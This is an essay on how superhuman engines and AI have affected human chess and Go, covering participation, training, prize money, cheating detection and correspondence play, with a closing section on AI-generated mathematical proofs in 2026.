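IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and by 2006 the best commercial engine had matched the highest rating any human has reached. Stockfish, a free engine that soon became one of the strongest, followed in 2008. People kept playing chess, but the later boom didn't come for more than a decade. Those years are good evidence that people don't give up chess because a machine plays it better, though they provide little evidence that engines attract players.

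The surge came in 2020, when the pandemic closed clubs and kept people at home. Streamers, who broadcast their games and talk to viewers as they play, were already gaining large audiences. In October Netflix released *The Queen's Gambit*, a drama about a fictional chess prodigy. SayChess' *Is The Chess (Twitch) Boom Over?* tracks the boom with figures Chess.com used to publish about its checks for cheating. The company reviewed 73 million games in November 2019, according to *Chess.com Month In Review* (2019), and 158 million a year later, according to *Chess.com Month in Review* (2020). The number of accounts it reviewed rose from 3.1 million to 7 million. Some of the increase could reflect more thorough checking.

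Free engine analysis had been available for more than ten years, so it can't explain why play doubled in a single year. The effects of the pandemic, the streamers and the series are harder to separate because they overlapped. *How AI Transformed Chess* credits the series with 12.2 million new Chess.com accounts within weeks, and reports that sales of chess sets rose 87 per cent and sales of chess books 603 per cent. Some of those buyers were surely bored by lockdown, but lockdown had begun in the spring, before the series came out. People buying chess sets probably weren't looking for better computer analysis.

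The pandemic also can't explain why Chess.com added 150 million accounts after 2022. The company's explanation includes the Indian teenager Gukesh Dommaraju becoming world champion in 2024, chess joining the Esports World Cup in 2025, and a 2026 Netflix documentary about Judit Polgar. These are all stories about people, and the company has an interest in describing its growth flatteringly. An engine contributed a good deal to the record month of January 2023. Chess.com had introduced Mittens, a deceptively strong program presented as a kitten, and so many people wanted to play it that the site crashed.

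Engines probably made chess easier to keep up once people had started. A beginner can find an opponent of the right strength at any hour, and a viewer who barely knows the rules can follow a grandmaster game because a bar beside the board shows the engine's estimate of who is winning. Lichess, a free site funded by donations, offered engine analysis to everyone early on. Lichess' *100,000,000 games played*, written when the site was much smaller, reported that daily games had doubled in a year while analysed games had tripled, to 6.2 million. Each analysis took about two minutes of computing. Many players clearly wanted the analysis, although they may have come to the site because it was free and had no adverts.

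### Learning from machines

Before chess computers, an ambitious player in a small town might have had nobody good to practise with. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) compared Western and Soviet players to test whether the computers helped. Chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977, but a Western embargo on electronics helped keep them out of the Soviet Union until about 1989. If the computers helped, Western players should have improved relative to Soviet players between those years, and their relative gain should have stopped growing once both groups could buy them.

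Access to chess computers raised a player's rating by about 11 Elo points on average, enough to make them about 3 per cent more likely to beat an opponent who had been their equal. The study records where players lived, not whether they owned a computer, so the benefit to those who used one was probably larger.

Many other things changed in the Soviet Union around 1989, so Gaessler and Piezunka looked for signs that computers were responsible. Early machines always opened the same way when they had the white pieces, so people usually took White when practising against them. In tournaments, Western players' moves improved more with White than with Black, though the difference was small enough to be chance. A stronger sign is that the machines mainly helped players weaker than the best computer on sale that year. They also helped more in countries with few chess events per player, where human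 partners were scarcer.

People with access to chess computers played in fewer tournaments. They also became worse at punishing blunders, presumably because computers don't leave a rook undefended out of tiredness. Neither effect would bother someone who cares only about getting stronger. But the computer also took something away from people who enjoyed the company at weekend tournaments, and from people who might have been practice partners for neighbours who no longer needed one.

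Players have also become more accurate over the long run. *Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020) used an engine to judge the moves in more than 24,000 professional games from the past 125 years. Players now reach a high standard at younger ages than earlier generations. Medical Xpress (2020) reports that the quality of play rose sharply in the 1990s, as players gained access to strong computer opponents. But databases of past games and online play also spread in those years, and professionals now play many more games than a century ago.

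*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) used 11.6 million moves from games between 1985 and 2021 to track the world's top 20 players, the top 20 under the age of 20 and the top 20 over 65. The best players' moves improved from the mid-1990s until the early 2010s and then levelled off. The juniors made their biggest gains in the late 1990s. Around the same time, the record for the youngest grandmaster fell from 15 years and 4 months in 1991 to 12 years and 7 months in 2002.

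In the late 2010s, AlphaZero and its successors began to evaluate positions with neural networks trained on huge numbers of games, whereas older engines used rules that programmers had written. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him "a very different player in terms of style". Yet Bilalić and colleagues found no clear improvement in the best players' accuracy. Top players were perhaps near the limit of what people can work out at the board, or the study may have ended too soon to show the benefit.

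### Who earns a living

Prize money at the top has become generous. Carlsen won the first Esports World Cup chess tournament in Riyadh in 2025 and took $250,000 of the $1.5 million prize fund, according to Rediff's *Carlsen wins first Esports World Cup chess crown* (2025). He won again in Paris in 2026, when the fund and first prize were the same. The Week in Chess' *Esports World Cup 2026 (Final)* (2026) lists the top four prizes, totaling $700,000, nearly half the fund.

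Traditional events pay less but still well. FIDE's *Wesley So claims his third Sinquefield Cup title* (2026) reports that the August 2026 tournament in St Louis had a prize fund of $475,000 for ten players. The organisers set aside $125,000 of it as a bonus for wins, since grandmasters who have prepared with engines can be very hard to beat.

Few people share in these prizes. According to Firstpost, Carlsen was the only player to win more than $1 million in 2025, followed by Fabiano Caruana with about $890,000. Only 26 players won more than $100,000. That still seems to be an improvement on 2018, when Anish Giri, ranked fourth in the world early the next year, won €24,806. The Chess Drum's *Can you make a living playing chess?* (2019) notes that that figure excludes appearance fees, sponsorship and national stipends, which can be worth much more than prizes to a leading player.

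Below that level, playing pays very little. In *The Death of the Professional*, the grandmaster Alex Colovic says he thinks playing chess has become an impossible profession for anyone outside the top 50, though he says the cut-off could as easily be 30 or 70. In the 1990s and 2000s, he and his friends made a living by travelling from one open tournament to the next. He blames the change on smaller prize funds, worse conditions for titled players and the many strong young opponents.

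Engines may have contributed to that last problem. Gaessler and Piezunka found that the gap between strong and weak players grew more slowly in the West than in the Soviet Union during the 1980s, as Western players trained with computers and the weaker ones caught up. If the same process is happening today, a grandmaster ranked 200th would have to beat more teenagers for the same prize. Colovic doesn't make this argument, and shrinking prize funds would have hurt him even without competition from teenagers.

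Many former professionals now coach. Colovic says coaching ruins their own chess, because they spend their time on pupils' openings and lose the appetite for nine straight days of hard thinking. His example is Oleg Korneev, who was once rated 2680 and ranked in the world's top 35. Korneev's rating later fell as low as 2457.

Coaching may not be safe from automation. A million people already use Chess.com's automated coaches, including one modelled on the former world champion Viswanathan Anand. In *State of Chess*, Vinay Bhat, who leads the company's work on AI, says the aim is a coach that follows users around the site, keeps track of their weaknesses and encourages them. Parents may still pay for a human coach, because a child who skips homework set by a program doesn't disappoint anyone. But coaches who mostly explain mistakes now compete with very cheap software.

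Streaming, recorded courses and commentary support other players. Hikaru Nakamura won about $589,000 in prizes in 2025 and is also one of the most popular chess streamers. A single video or course can reach a huge audience, so this work also goes mostly to a few stars. Chess.com has 668 staff, or about one for every 14,500 daily users. Chess looks like the evening-classes version of the invented pottery town, plus a few potters who sell to collectors. Participation is higher than ever, but it creates very little paid work.

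### Watching people and watching engines

Chess spectators prefer to watch people, even though engines play better. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) streams games between the strongest programs for free, most of the year. Its audience is usually in the hundreds, with a few thousand for a big final. World championship matches between people attract hundreds of thousands of viewers at once, even though an engine running beside the broadcast repeatedly shows the players' mistakes.

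Chess is one of the clearest examples of what Philip Trammell calls a human-intrinsic good. Viewers know who is playing and can watch engine games for free, yet they overwhelmingly choose human games, where they can follow a career, take sides and see someone crack under pressure. Mistakes may well make human games more enjoyable to watch, even though they lower the quality of play.

People still spend far more time playing chess than watching it, at least on Chess.com. People watched 3.9 million hours of its broadcasts in the first quarter of 2026. If an average game lasts only five minutes, the games played on the site that quarter took more than 200 million hours. Independent streamers would add to the viewing total but are unlikely to close the gap. Interest in professional chess also doesn't always rise with participation. Chess.com's live final in London sold out, with twice the audience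 of the previous one in Paris, but readership of its chess news fell by 62 per cent in a year. This matters for the employment claim because professionals need an audience, and people can play every day without watching professionals.

### Correspondence chess, where engines are legal

Correspondence players used to mail their moves on cards and now enter them on a server. They have always been free to consult books, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines too. The American player Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship under these rules. He says in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) that he finished with a score of +2 (two more wins than losses) and that one of his wins came from a clerical error. Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship, in the 1960s, with +12.

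Until a few years before his title, Edwards could still use better research to beat opponents who had engines. In one game he reached a position where a well-known opening book recommended a move that won a pawn but led to an endgame Black could draw with a blockade. Engines of the time favored the extra pawn because they couldn't search far enough ahead to find the blockade. Edwards found a different rook move that led to a winnable endgame. In another game, from 2017, he prepared a move that seemed to lose a piece but turned out to be very strong. Anand reached the same position a month after that game ended and chose a different move.

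Neural network engines removed most of these opportunities. In a world championship final game against Sergey Osipov, Edwards tried a plan he thought was too long for the engines to calculate. He would shuffle his pieces until Black had to push one pawn all the way up the board. Getting the pawn to the first target square took 37 moves. The next step would have needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is enough for a draw under the rules. He tried another route, and the game was drawn after 119 moves.

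Edwards calls correspondence chess the canary in the coal mine, and expects accountants, doctors, lawyers and others to come under similar stress within a decade. The comparison works for one part of their jobs. If software gives better advice than the expert, the expert has less to add, and those who once stood out for careful research lose their advantage. But a correspondence player can win only if the opponent, who has the same engine, makes a mistake, whereas two accounting firms with identical software can both do their clients' tax returns perfectly. A draw rate near 100 per cent shows what happens to a contest when everyone has excellent help, and is less informative about work that people do for its results.

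### A trial of new scoring

Around 98 per cent of games in many correspondence tournaments are drawn, according to *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025). Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster, organised a tournament to try a scoring system devised by Venceslav Rutar. Thirteen players, ten of them grandmasters, began 78 games on 15 November 2025. At a 98 per cent draw rate, only one or two of those games would have a winner.

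The system separates draws by who has more material, meaning the total value of the pieces left on the board. Rutar and other readers explain it in the discussion below Nickel's article:

- A win scores 5 points and a loss 0.
- A draw in which one player has more material scores 3 points for that player and 1 for the other.
- A draw with equal material, or one agreed before move 31, scores 2 points each.

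A player who drew all 12 games with equal material would get 24 points, and one who ended two of those draws a piece ahead would get 26. Under normal scoring, they would tie. Because White moves first and is more likely to come out ahead, Rutar expects White to avoid quick draws and Black to be happy with a draw on equal material.

One reader objected that having more pieces doesn't always mean having the better position, and that players would stop sacrificing material for an attack. That would be a loss, since sacrifices are among the things people most enjoy in chess. The system also doesn't address why the players draw. It may produce a clear winner, but the winner could just be whoever had better hardware or more patience with the engine.

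No final result seems to have appeared by early December 2026, which isn't surprising at this pace. KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* (2026) describes a seven-player correspondence final that ran from August 2022 to June 2026.

Another experiment forces players to start from unbalanced openings, as TCEC does to stop its engines from drawing every game. In the forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (Uski, 2025), one participant, Harvey Williamson, says it is nice to play in an event where 99 per cent of games won't be draws. The players in these trials evidently still get something other than money out of correspondence chess, since the prize fund for Nickel's whole tournament was only $2,000.

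### Human-computer teams

In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in which both players could check their ideas on a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month before. The computers caught both players' tactical oversights, which removed one of Kasparov's main advantages.

The format became better known in 2005, when an online tournament allowed any mixture of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. They were good at deciding which engine to trust in each kind of position and what to have it examine further. Writers on technology took this as evidence that a person working with a machine would beat either alone.

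The tournament series ended in 2008, and human-computer chess never gained much of an audience. It in effect survives as correspondence chess. Edwards's wins show that a skilled person could still improve on an engine's choices in 2017, twenty years after Deep Blue. By the time he won his title a few years later, that had become extremely difficult. People therefore remained useful partners long after machines overtook them, but only while the engines had weaknesses that people could spot.

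Engines have also changed over-the-board chess, though players can't use them during a game. Professionals study openings with engines at home and may play 20 moves from memory. One response is freestyle chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row before each game so that memorised openings are useless. It is unrelated to the human-computer tournaments that were also called freestyle. FIDE held its first world championship under the freestyle name in February 2026, with a $300,000 prize fund (Behrend, 2026, *Magnus Carlsen wins 2026 FIDE Freestyle World Championship*).

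### Policing the ban

Chess between humans depends on a ban on engines, which anyone with a phone can break. Chess.com reports each month how many accounts it closes for cheating.

| | Accounts closed for cheating | Titled players among them |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 6,071 | 8 |
| November 2020 | 18,511 | 9 |
| November 2025 | about 126,000 | 16 |
| May 2026 | 163,856 | 20 |
| June 2026 | 148,623 | 18 |

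Most of the increase probably comes from growth in the number of players. The accounts closed in November 2019 were about 0.2 per cent of those reviewed that month, and the accounts closed in mid-2025 were 0.3 per cent of active users. These figures count only the cheats the company caught, so they rise when detection improves and leave out careful cheats.

When Chess.com closes a cheat's account, it refunds the rating points that the cheat's opponents lost. *Ratings, Prizes, And More This Month At Chess.com* (2026) reports 51 million points refunded in May 2026, or about 313 for each closed account. If a player typically loses eight points per defeat, cheats spoiled around 6.4 million games that month. Someone who plays every day would then meet a detected cheat about once every six weeks, which is annoying but evidently doesn't drive most people away. *Bears, Bullet, Brilliant* (2026) reports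 a slightly lower total for June, 46 million points.

A team of 30 people handles these cases, or about 5,000 closures per person each month, so most of the work must be automated. Detection systems compare a player's moves with an engine's choices to check whether they match too closely for someone of that rating. They can also use timing, since a person usually plays an obvious recapture faster than a difficult sacrifice. These methods work well against a beginner who copies every move, but much less well against a grandmaster who needs help only once or twice in a game and would have found most of the engine's moves anyway.

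Since September 2025, Chess.com has required players in events with prize money to run a monitoring program called Proctor. The company reports significantly less cheating in those events, though *Fair Play Update* (2025) gives no figure. But monitoring inconveniences honest players. Caruana and the Indian grandmaster Raunak Sadhwani complained publicly in early 2026 after they got no opponent and no points in a round of a qualifying event. The company's chief chess officer, Danny Rensch, replied that players' own connections and devices caused many of the problems blamed on Proctor. Chess.com nevertheless changed the rule so that a player who loses connection gets an opponent in the next round.

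Suspicion of cheating can do harm even without proof. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, spent about a year publicly suggesting that the American grandmaster and streamer Daniel Naroditsky had cheated online. Naroditsky denied it. Shortly before his death in October 2025, at 29, he said that people now assumed the worst whenever he played well. FIDE's president then referred Kramnik's public statements to the federation's ethics commission. An innocent player in Naroditsky's position has no good way to prove his innocence, because an accuser would cite a record of excellent moves as evidence of cheating.

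The most famous dispute began at the Sinquefield Cup in September 2022, when Carlsen lost to the 19-year-old American Hans Niemann and withdrew. Niemann admitted that he had cheated online as a teenager, and Carlsen later accused him of cheating more, and more recently, than he had admitted. Chess.com concluded that Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, but nobody found evidence that he had cheated over the board. Niemann sued Carlsen and Chess.com for $100 million, and the parties settled in 2023. FIDE's ethics commission cleared Carlsen of making a reckless accusation but fined him €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason. Carlsen won the freestyle world championship in February 2026, and Niemann came fifth.

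## Professional Go since AlphaGo

Go players had far less warning than chess players, who had watched engines catch up with them over decades. In Go, two people take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever surrounds more of the board wins. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. AlphaGo's most famous move was the 37th of the second game. Dean (2026) recalls in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000.

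Professionals now play better openings, and the best of them earn a great deal. But many think studying with AI has made the game less artistic. Japan also has far fewer Go players than it once did, although most of that decline came before AlphaGo.

### What Lee Sedol thought he had lost

Lee was partly curious at first. During the match he called AlphaGo creative, and afterwards The New York Times quoted him as saying it had made him realise he must study Go more. Yet he retired in November 2019, aged 36. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the best player in the world, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He had other reasons to leave, including a long dispute with the Korean players' association and the rise of younger opponents.

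Lee Sedol marked his retirement with three games against a Korean program called HanDol. He won only one, with a two-stone head start. Afterwards, according to the American Go E-Journal (2019), he said he used to call Go his life but now thought there was more to his life than Go.

His complaint has since become more specific. In 2024 he compared learning from AI to looking at an answer sheet, and said that playing AlphaGo had felt like hitting a tennis ball against a wall because it had no sense of a game's rhythm (Asia Business Daily, *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*). In February 2026 he told Michelle Kim of MIT Technology Review that he had learned Go as an art, and that "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art" (quoted in *Article*, a chess programming forum thread on the interview; smatovic, 2026).

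A player could accept being second to a machine and still mind copying from it. Before AlphaGo, someone who found a good new opening had discovered something nobody knew. Now a program can usually show within seconds whether the opening works, and may have ranked it above the alternatives before the player found it.

In September 2026 Lee said Go had shown that people's ability rises quickly as they understand and learn from AI (장 2026, *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*). He also called the gap between himself and Shin Jinseo, today's top player, the difference between heaven and earth. This is consistent with his complaint, since a game can produce better players and still be less satisfying to master.

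### Players who enjoy learning from AI

Fan Hui, then the European champion, lost to AlphaGo 5–0 in private a few months before Lee's match. He then helped DeepMind test the program, and he called its 37th move in the second game against Lee beautiful. He said playing against AlphaGo had improved his own game, and his world ranking rose from the 600s to the 300s within months.

The American teacher and streamer Nate Morse describes a similar pleasure in an interview with Lantz, in *go lives*. Morse studies with KataGo, a free program that estimates which side is ahead and by how many points. He guesses that a different move would have gained half a point, tries it, finds that it loses three, and works out why. He says that before AI he would probably have had to go to Asia to find enough strong players to answer such questions. He also says that Shin Jinseo sometimes tells viewers that KataGo's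 recommended move is a mistake and another is correct.

Morse agrees with Lee that treating Go as an answer sheet spoils it, but thinks players can avoid doing so. This is easier for amateurs than for professionals. An amateur who wants to discover openings alone can switch KataGo off and play other people who do the same. A professional who switches it off will face opponents who have studied the program's openings, and may start many games slightly behind.

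### Whether professionals play better

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each one, KataGo chose the move it rated best and estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the player's own. A move's quality is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move would give the player a 55 per cent chance of winning and the player's own move gives 52, the quality is 97.

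Quality changed little between 1950 and 2016 and then rose sharply. To measure novelty, the researchers looked for the first move in each game that made its sequence different from every earlier game in the database. These moves began to come earlier and got better. The table shows average quality in percentage points, compared with other moves before superhuman AI, after adjusting for the player and the move number.

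| | Before superhuman AI | After superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Before AlphaGo, trying a new move lowered a player's chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points more than an ordinary move did. Afterwards, the difference was only about 0.1 points. Each player makes 30 of a game's first 60 moves, so an improvement of 0.6 points per move adds up, by a crude estimate, to about 18 points against an opponent who still plays at the old standard.

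Memorising the program's moves does not seem to explain all of the improvement. When the researchers removed the roughly 40 per cent of moves that matched KataGo's first choice, the remaining moves still improved in much the same way. Players also got better at replying when an opponent had just departed from the program's choice, and at moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99 per cent of games differed from every earlier game, so the players in them could not have memorised the whole position.

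These tests rule out the simplest kind of copying but not every kind. A player might still have learned KataGo's second choice, which is often nearly as good, or memorised a sequence for one corner and used it on a board that was otherwise new.

The study also covers only the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier research had found that people learned from AI mostly in the opening. *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a blog post by the competitive player TuesdayBornWhale (2025), argues that the data suggest AI has had minimal impact on human performance, because the gains come where players can imitate it. This seems too dismissive, since a better opening is still better play. But professional games last 216 moves on average, so the study can't show that people now play whole games better.

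*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) gives a better idea than the 2023 study of how professionals learned. It examined 1.3 million moves by 357 Korean professionals. The players could see AlphaGo's moves from March 2016, but they improved meaningfully only after October 2017. By then they had open-source programs that would evaluate any alternative and show how the game might continue. They may also have needed time, or more examples than AlphaGo's few published games. Still, the timing suggests that they learned little from seeing AlphaGo's moves alone and that they learned by asking questions, as Morse does.

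### How new moves led to similar openings

Professionals start most games with joseki, standard sequences for the corners that give both sides a fair result. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tracked the first eight moves of these sequences in professional games from 2003 to 2021. Before players had AI programs, the four most common patterns made up between 8 and 13 per cent of play. Afterwards their share reached 37 per cent. One pattern that almost nobody had played rose to 18.7 per cent.

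Another measure, an index of concentration, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is equivalent to a drop from 200 equally common patterns to 20. The new favourites are better than the old ones in that they leave the two sides more evenly balanced.

This can happen while whole games become more original, because Choi and colleagues count patterns in a single corner and a Go board has four. With only four patterns, players could still fill the corners in 256 ways, before varying the order of play. They can also leave a pattern unfinished. Morse says AI's main lesson about openings was that at any point in a standard sequence, something elsewhere on the board may matter more.

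Fans can still reasonably feel that professional Go has lost some of its individual style. In the 1980s, the Japanese professional Takemiya Masaki was famous for building huge frameworks towards the centre, and people could often recognise his games from the opening. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, a summary of Kim's article, reports that professionals now train by copying KataGo's moves rather than developing a style of their own.

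Even so, Shin Jinseo, the best player in the world, matches the program's choice on only 37.5 per cent of his moves, compared with an average of 28.5 per cent for professionals, according to Live in the Future. Choi and colleagues found that players now spend less time on the standard patterns and more on the later stages, which they can't prepare. Personal style may therefore survive in the middle of the game, though neither study measured it there.

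### Who gained from the new training

Lee had expected AI to narrow the gap in strength between professionals, but he said in July 2026 that it had become almost impossible for lower-ranked players to beat the top ones, because the top players understood the programs better (Jo, 2026, *Lee Sedol Says AI Will Widen Social Gaps*). Choi and colleagues' figures fit this explanation. By 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 67 per cent of openings by the top tenth of professionals and 53 per cent of those by the bottom tenth. But these figures only measure adoption of the new patterns, so they don't show which players improved most.

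In chess, early computers seem to have narrowed the gap between strong and weak players. The difference from Go may be that chess computers in the 1980s were too weak for the best players to learn from. Every Go player can learn from KataGo, but it doesn't explain its moves, so players who already understand the game well can learn more from it.

Kim's article also reports gains for women, who now have the same access to a superhuman training partner as men. Professionals used to learn largely by studying with other strong players, most of whom were men, so a woman without good connections could miss much of this training. In 2022 Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament (Griffin, 2026, *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*). Access to AI is a plausible explanation for women's gains, but one finalist can't establish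 it. Choi was already the leading woman before the programs came out, and Rui Naiwei had won one of Korea's main open titles in 2000.

### Shin Jinseo's match against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jinseo played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap, losing the first and winning the other two. The announced prize was 300 million won (around $200,000) and a Genesis car (이, 2026, *2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결*). Morse says the sponsors were wealthy Korean businessmen who follow professional Go, and confirms that Shin won the car.

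In an even game, Black moves first and White gets about seven points in compensation. In this match Shin Jinseo, playing Black, placed two stones before KataGo's first move, and KataGo got only half a point. Morse values Shin's advantage at about 18 points. Lantz calls it slight because it amounts to roughly one extra move. But it is large at a level where, as Morse says, a one-point mistake can almost count as severe.

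Shin Jinseo blamed his state of mind for his loss in the first game. KataGo's odd third move made him suspect that it was setting traps. He played too cautiously, then too aggressively, and resigned.

In the second game he steered one corner into a long, complicated joseki that he had memorised, largely from KataGo's own analysis. He won by 4.5 points after nearly five hours, becoming the first person to beat the strongest Go program in an official game, according to *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026). In the third game he gave up points to keep the position simple and won by 11.5, losing only about seven points of his head start.

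KataGo could have been a tougher opponent. The organisers did not let it think during Shin Jinseo's turns or use its handicap mode, which makes it play more aggressively when it starts behind. Morse says that FineArt, another top program, wins about 90 per cent of its casual two-stone games against professionals. At that rate, a player would win at least two games out of three less than 3 per cent of the time. But Shin Jinseo is much better than the average professional, and he had far longer to think than in those casual games, which usually allow a minute a move. The organisers plan to repeat the match every year and may make KataGo gradually stronger.

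People were interested even though nobody thought a human could beat KataGo on equal terms. The handicap made the result uncertain again, and viewers could watch a person try to get closer to the machine than anyone had before. A newspaper columnist who knows little about Go found the result "deeply moving" (Koo, 2026, *Customized Youth Employment Measures Are Urgent*). Some foreign readers may have misunderstood the result, because PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, doesn't mention the handicap.

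The match is good evidence that a human contest can attract attention and money long after machines have surpassed human players. It is much weaker evidence about jobs, because the sponsors needed only one player, and he was already the most successful in the world.

### Who earns money from Go

By November 2026, Shin Jinseo had won a Korean record 11 billion won (about $7.5 million) in prize money, according to *바둑으로 110억원 번 신진서 9단, 박정환 꺾고 韓 통산 상금 1위* (권, 2026). He averaged nearly 800 million won a year over his 14 years as a professional.

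Women's events are much smaller. The American Go E-Journal reports that a notable Korean women's tournament had a prize fund of 121 million won, with 50 million going to the winner. Many professionals also teach. As in chess, players outside the top group who lose more often to the leaders will win less prize money, even if AI has improved their game.

The number of professionals is a poor measure of demand for them, because the national associations decide how many newcomers to admit each year and professionals often keep their status for life. Sponsorship measures demand more directly.

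Newspapers have traditionally paid for Japan's main tournaments, and they have been losing readers for years. The newspaper that sponsors the Honinbo, the country's oldest title, cut the first prize from ¥28 million to ¥8.5 million for the 2024 edition and shortened the final from seven games to five. The Nihon Ki-in, Japan's main professional body, closed its weekly Go newspaper in 2023. These cuts came seven years after AlphaGo's victory in 2016, at companies with serious problems of their own. Sponsors would probably have left sooner if AI had destroyed interest in watching people play.

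Professional Go has also gained some new sponsors. In October 2026 the Nihon Ki-in invited fans to guess the winner of the ninth SGW Cup, a company-sponsored tournament (日本棋院, *優勝予想クイズ実施中10/30まで【第9回SGW杯中庸戦】*). If the tournament is held yearly, it began after Lee's defeat.

### Why Go has fewer players

Estimates of how many people play Go vary widely, partly because some count everyone who knows the rules. A 2016 survey by the International Go Federation found that about 46 million people knew how to play and 20 million were current players, mostly in East Asia, but a single survey can't show what AlphaGo changed. Chinese estimates also run to tens of millions, partly because private schools teach Go to children, but they are too rough to show a turning point in 2016.

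Japan has the most useful series, from an annual survey of leisure activities.

| | People in Japan who played Go in the past year |
|---|---|
| Early 1980s | more than 10 million |
| 2010 | about 6 million |
| 2015 | about 2.5 million |
| 2022 | about 1.3 million |

The method changed in 2009, so the oldest figure is hard to compare with the rest. But the number of players fell by about 16 per cent a year from 2010 to 2015, before AlphaGo played Lee, and by about 9 per cent a year from 2015 to 2022. AlphaGo may have discouraged some people, but it can't have started the decline, which slowed after the match.

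Age explains more of the fall in the number of players in Japan. Many are men past retirement age who learned Go when it was a normal way to spend time with colleagues. As they die or stop playing, too few young people replace them. Teenagers can choose from video games, phones and streaming, and a beginner at Go may need weeks to see why one position is better than another.

Korea has similar problems. In 1997 Myongji University opened what was then the world's only university department of Go studies. The university closed the department to new students starting in 2025, citing its finances and the falling number of players. Students and staff went to court but failed to stop the closure. Korean universities in general are short of students, because births fell from more than 700,000 a year in the mid-1990s to about 230,000 in 2023. The closure removed a route into teaching and research,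 but it is weak evidence that AI made Go less attractive.

Programs overtook professionals at shogi, or Japanese chess, at about the same time as at Go, and in 2017 one beat the holder of shogi's most prestigious title. The same leisure survey recorded a jump in the number of shogi players that year, because a 14-year-old professional, Fujii Sota, had won his first 29 official games. The number later fell back, but shogi still has several times as many players as Go in Japan, and Fujii trains with AI too.

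Go has had its own surges in popularity. Around 2000, the manga *Hikaru no Go*, about a boy who meets the ghost of a Go master, brought many Japanese children to the game. In 2023, the Korean drama *The Glory*, whose heroine learns Go as part of a plan for revenge, got novices interested and prompted universities to ask for lectures. In Asia Business Daily's *Song Hye-kyo Interested After Watching Big Go Game*, a 27-year-old student said he became interested in Go because the show's star played it.

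## Mathematicians and programmers since 2025

Go players may study with AI but must compete without it, whereas anyone may use AI to prove a theorem or write a program. AI now does much of the work that used to earn mathematicians and programmers their pay and reputations. The change is so recent that the evidence consists mainly of essays, surveys and short experiments.

### What AI proved in 2026

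On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open mathematics problems. It had given its model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). By OpenAI's count, the manuscripts fully solve 63 per cent of the 372 and settle special cases of another 27 per cent (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs. Leech and colleagues guess that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. Even if OpenAI spent $1,000 on each of the 4,000 problems, it would have spent about $11,000 for each problem in the release, much less than a mathematician's annual salary.

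The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Three days later Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s, and OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. The conjecture compares two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas look almost the same, and the determinant can be calculated quickly. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson described the news in a post called *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) and added that he wouldn't call the drinking sad.

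### Mathematicians who hoped to be first

Mathematicians have never agreed on what their field is for. Braverman (2026) notes in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* that some say it is for human understanding, some treat it as a competitive sport, and others care most about joy, education or applications. They rarely had to choose between these aims, because the person who first proved a hard theorem usually also understood it best.

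The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), Aaronson writes that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who is also a complexity theorist, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. The release vindicated her long-held belief in the conjecture, but she lost the chance to prove it first. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help and compared it to something written on psychedelics. She still suspects that a more natural proof exists, and thinks mathematics could become heavenly for people with creative ideas that AI can help to check and carry out.

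Another case came in November, when three computer scientists posted a faster method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a network. Moshkovitz had spent about two years on this problem. The three wrote that AI had generated the main ideas and that their own work was checking the result and making it clearer.

Olle Häggström had a similar experience with percolation theory, which studies how things spread through random networks. *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event* (Häggström, 2026) links to five October papers on problems he had tried and failed to solve in the 1990s and early 2000s.

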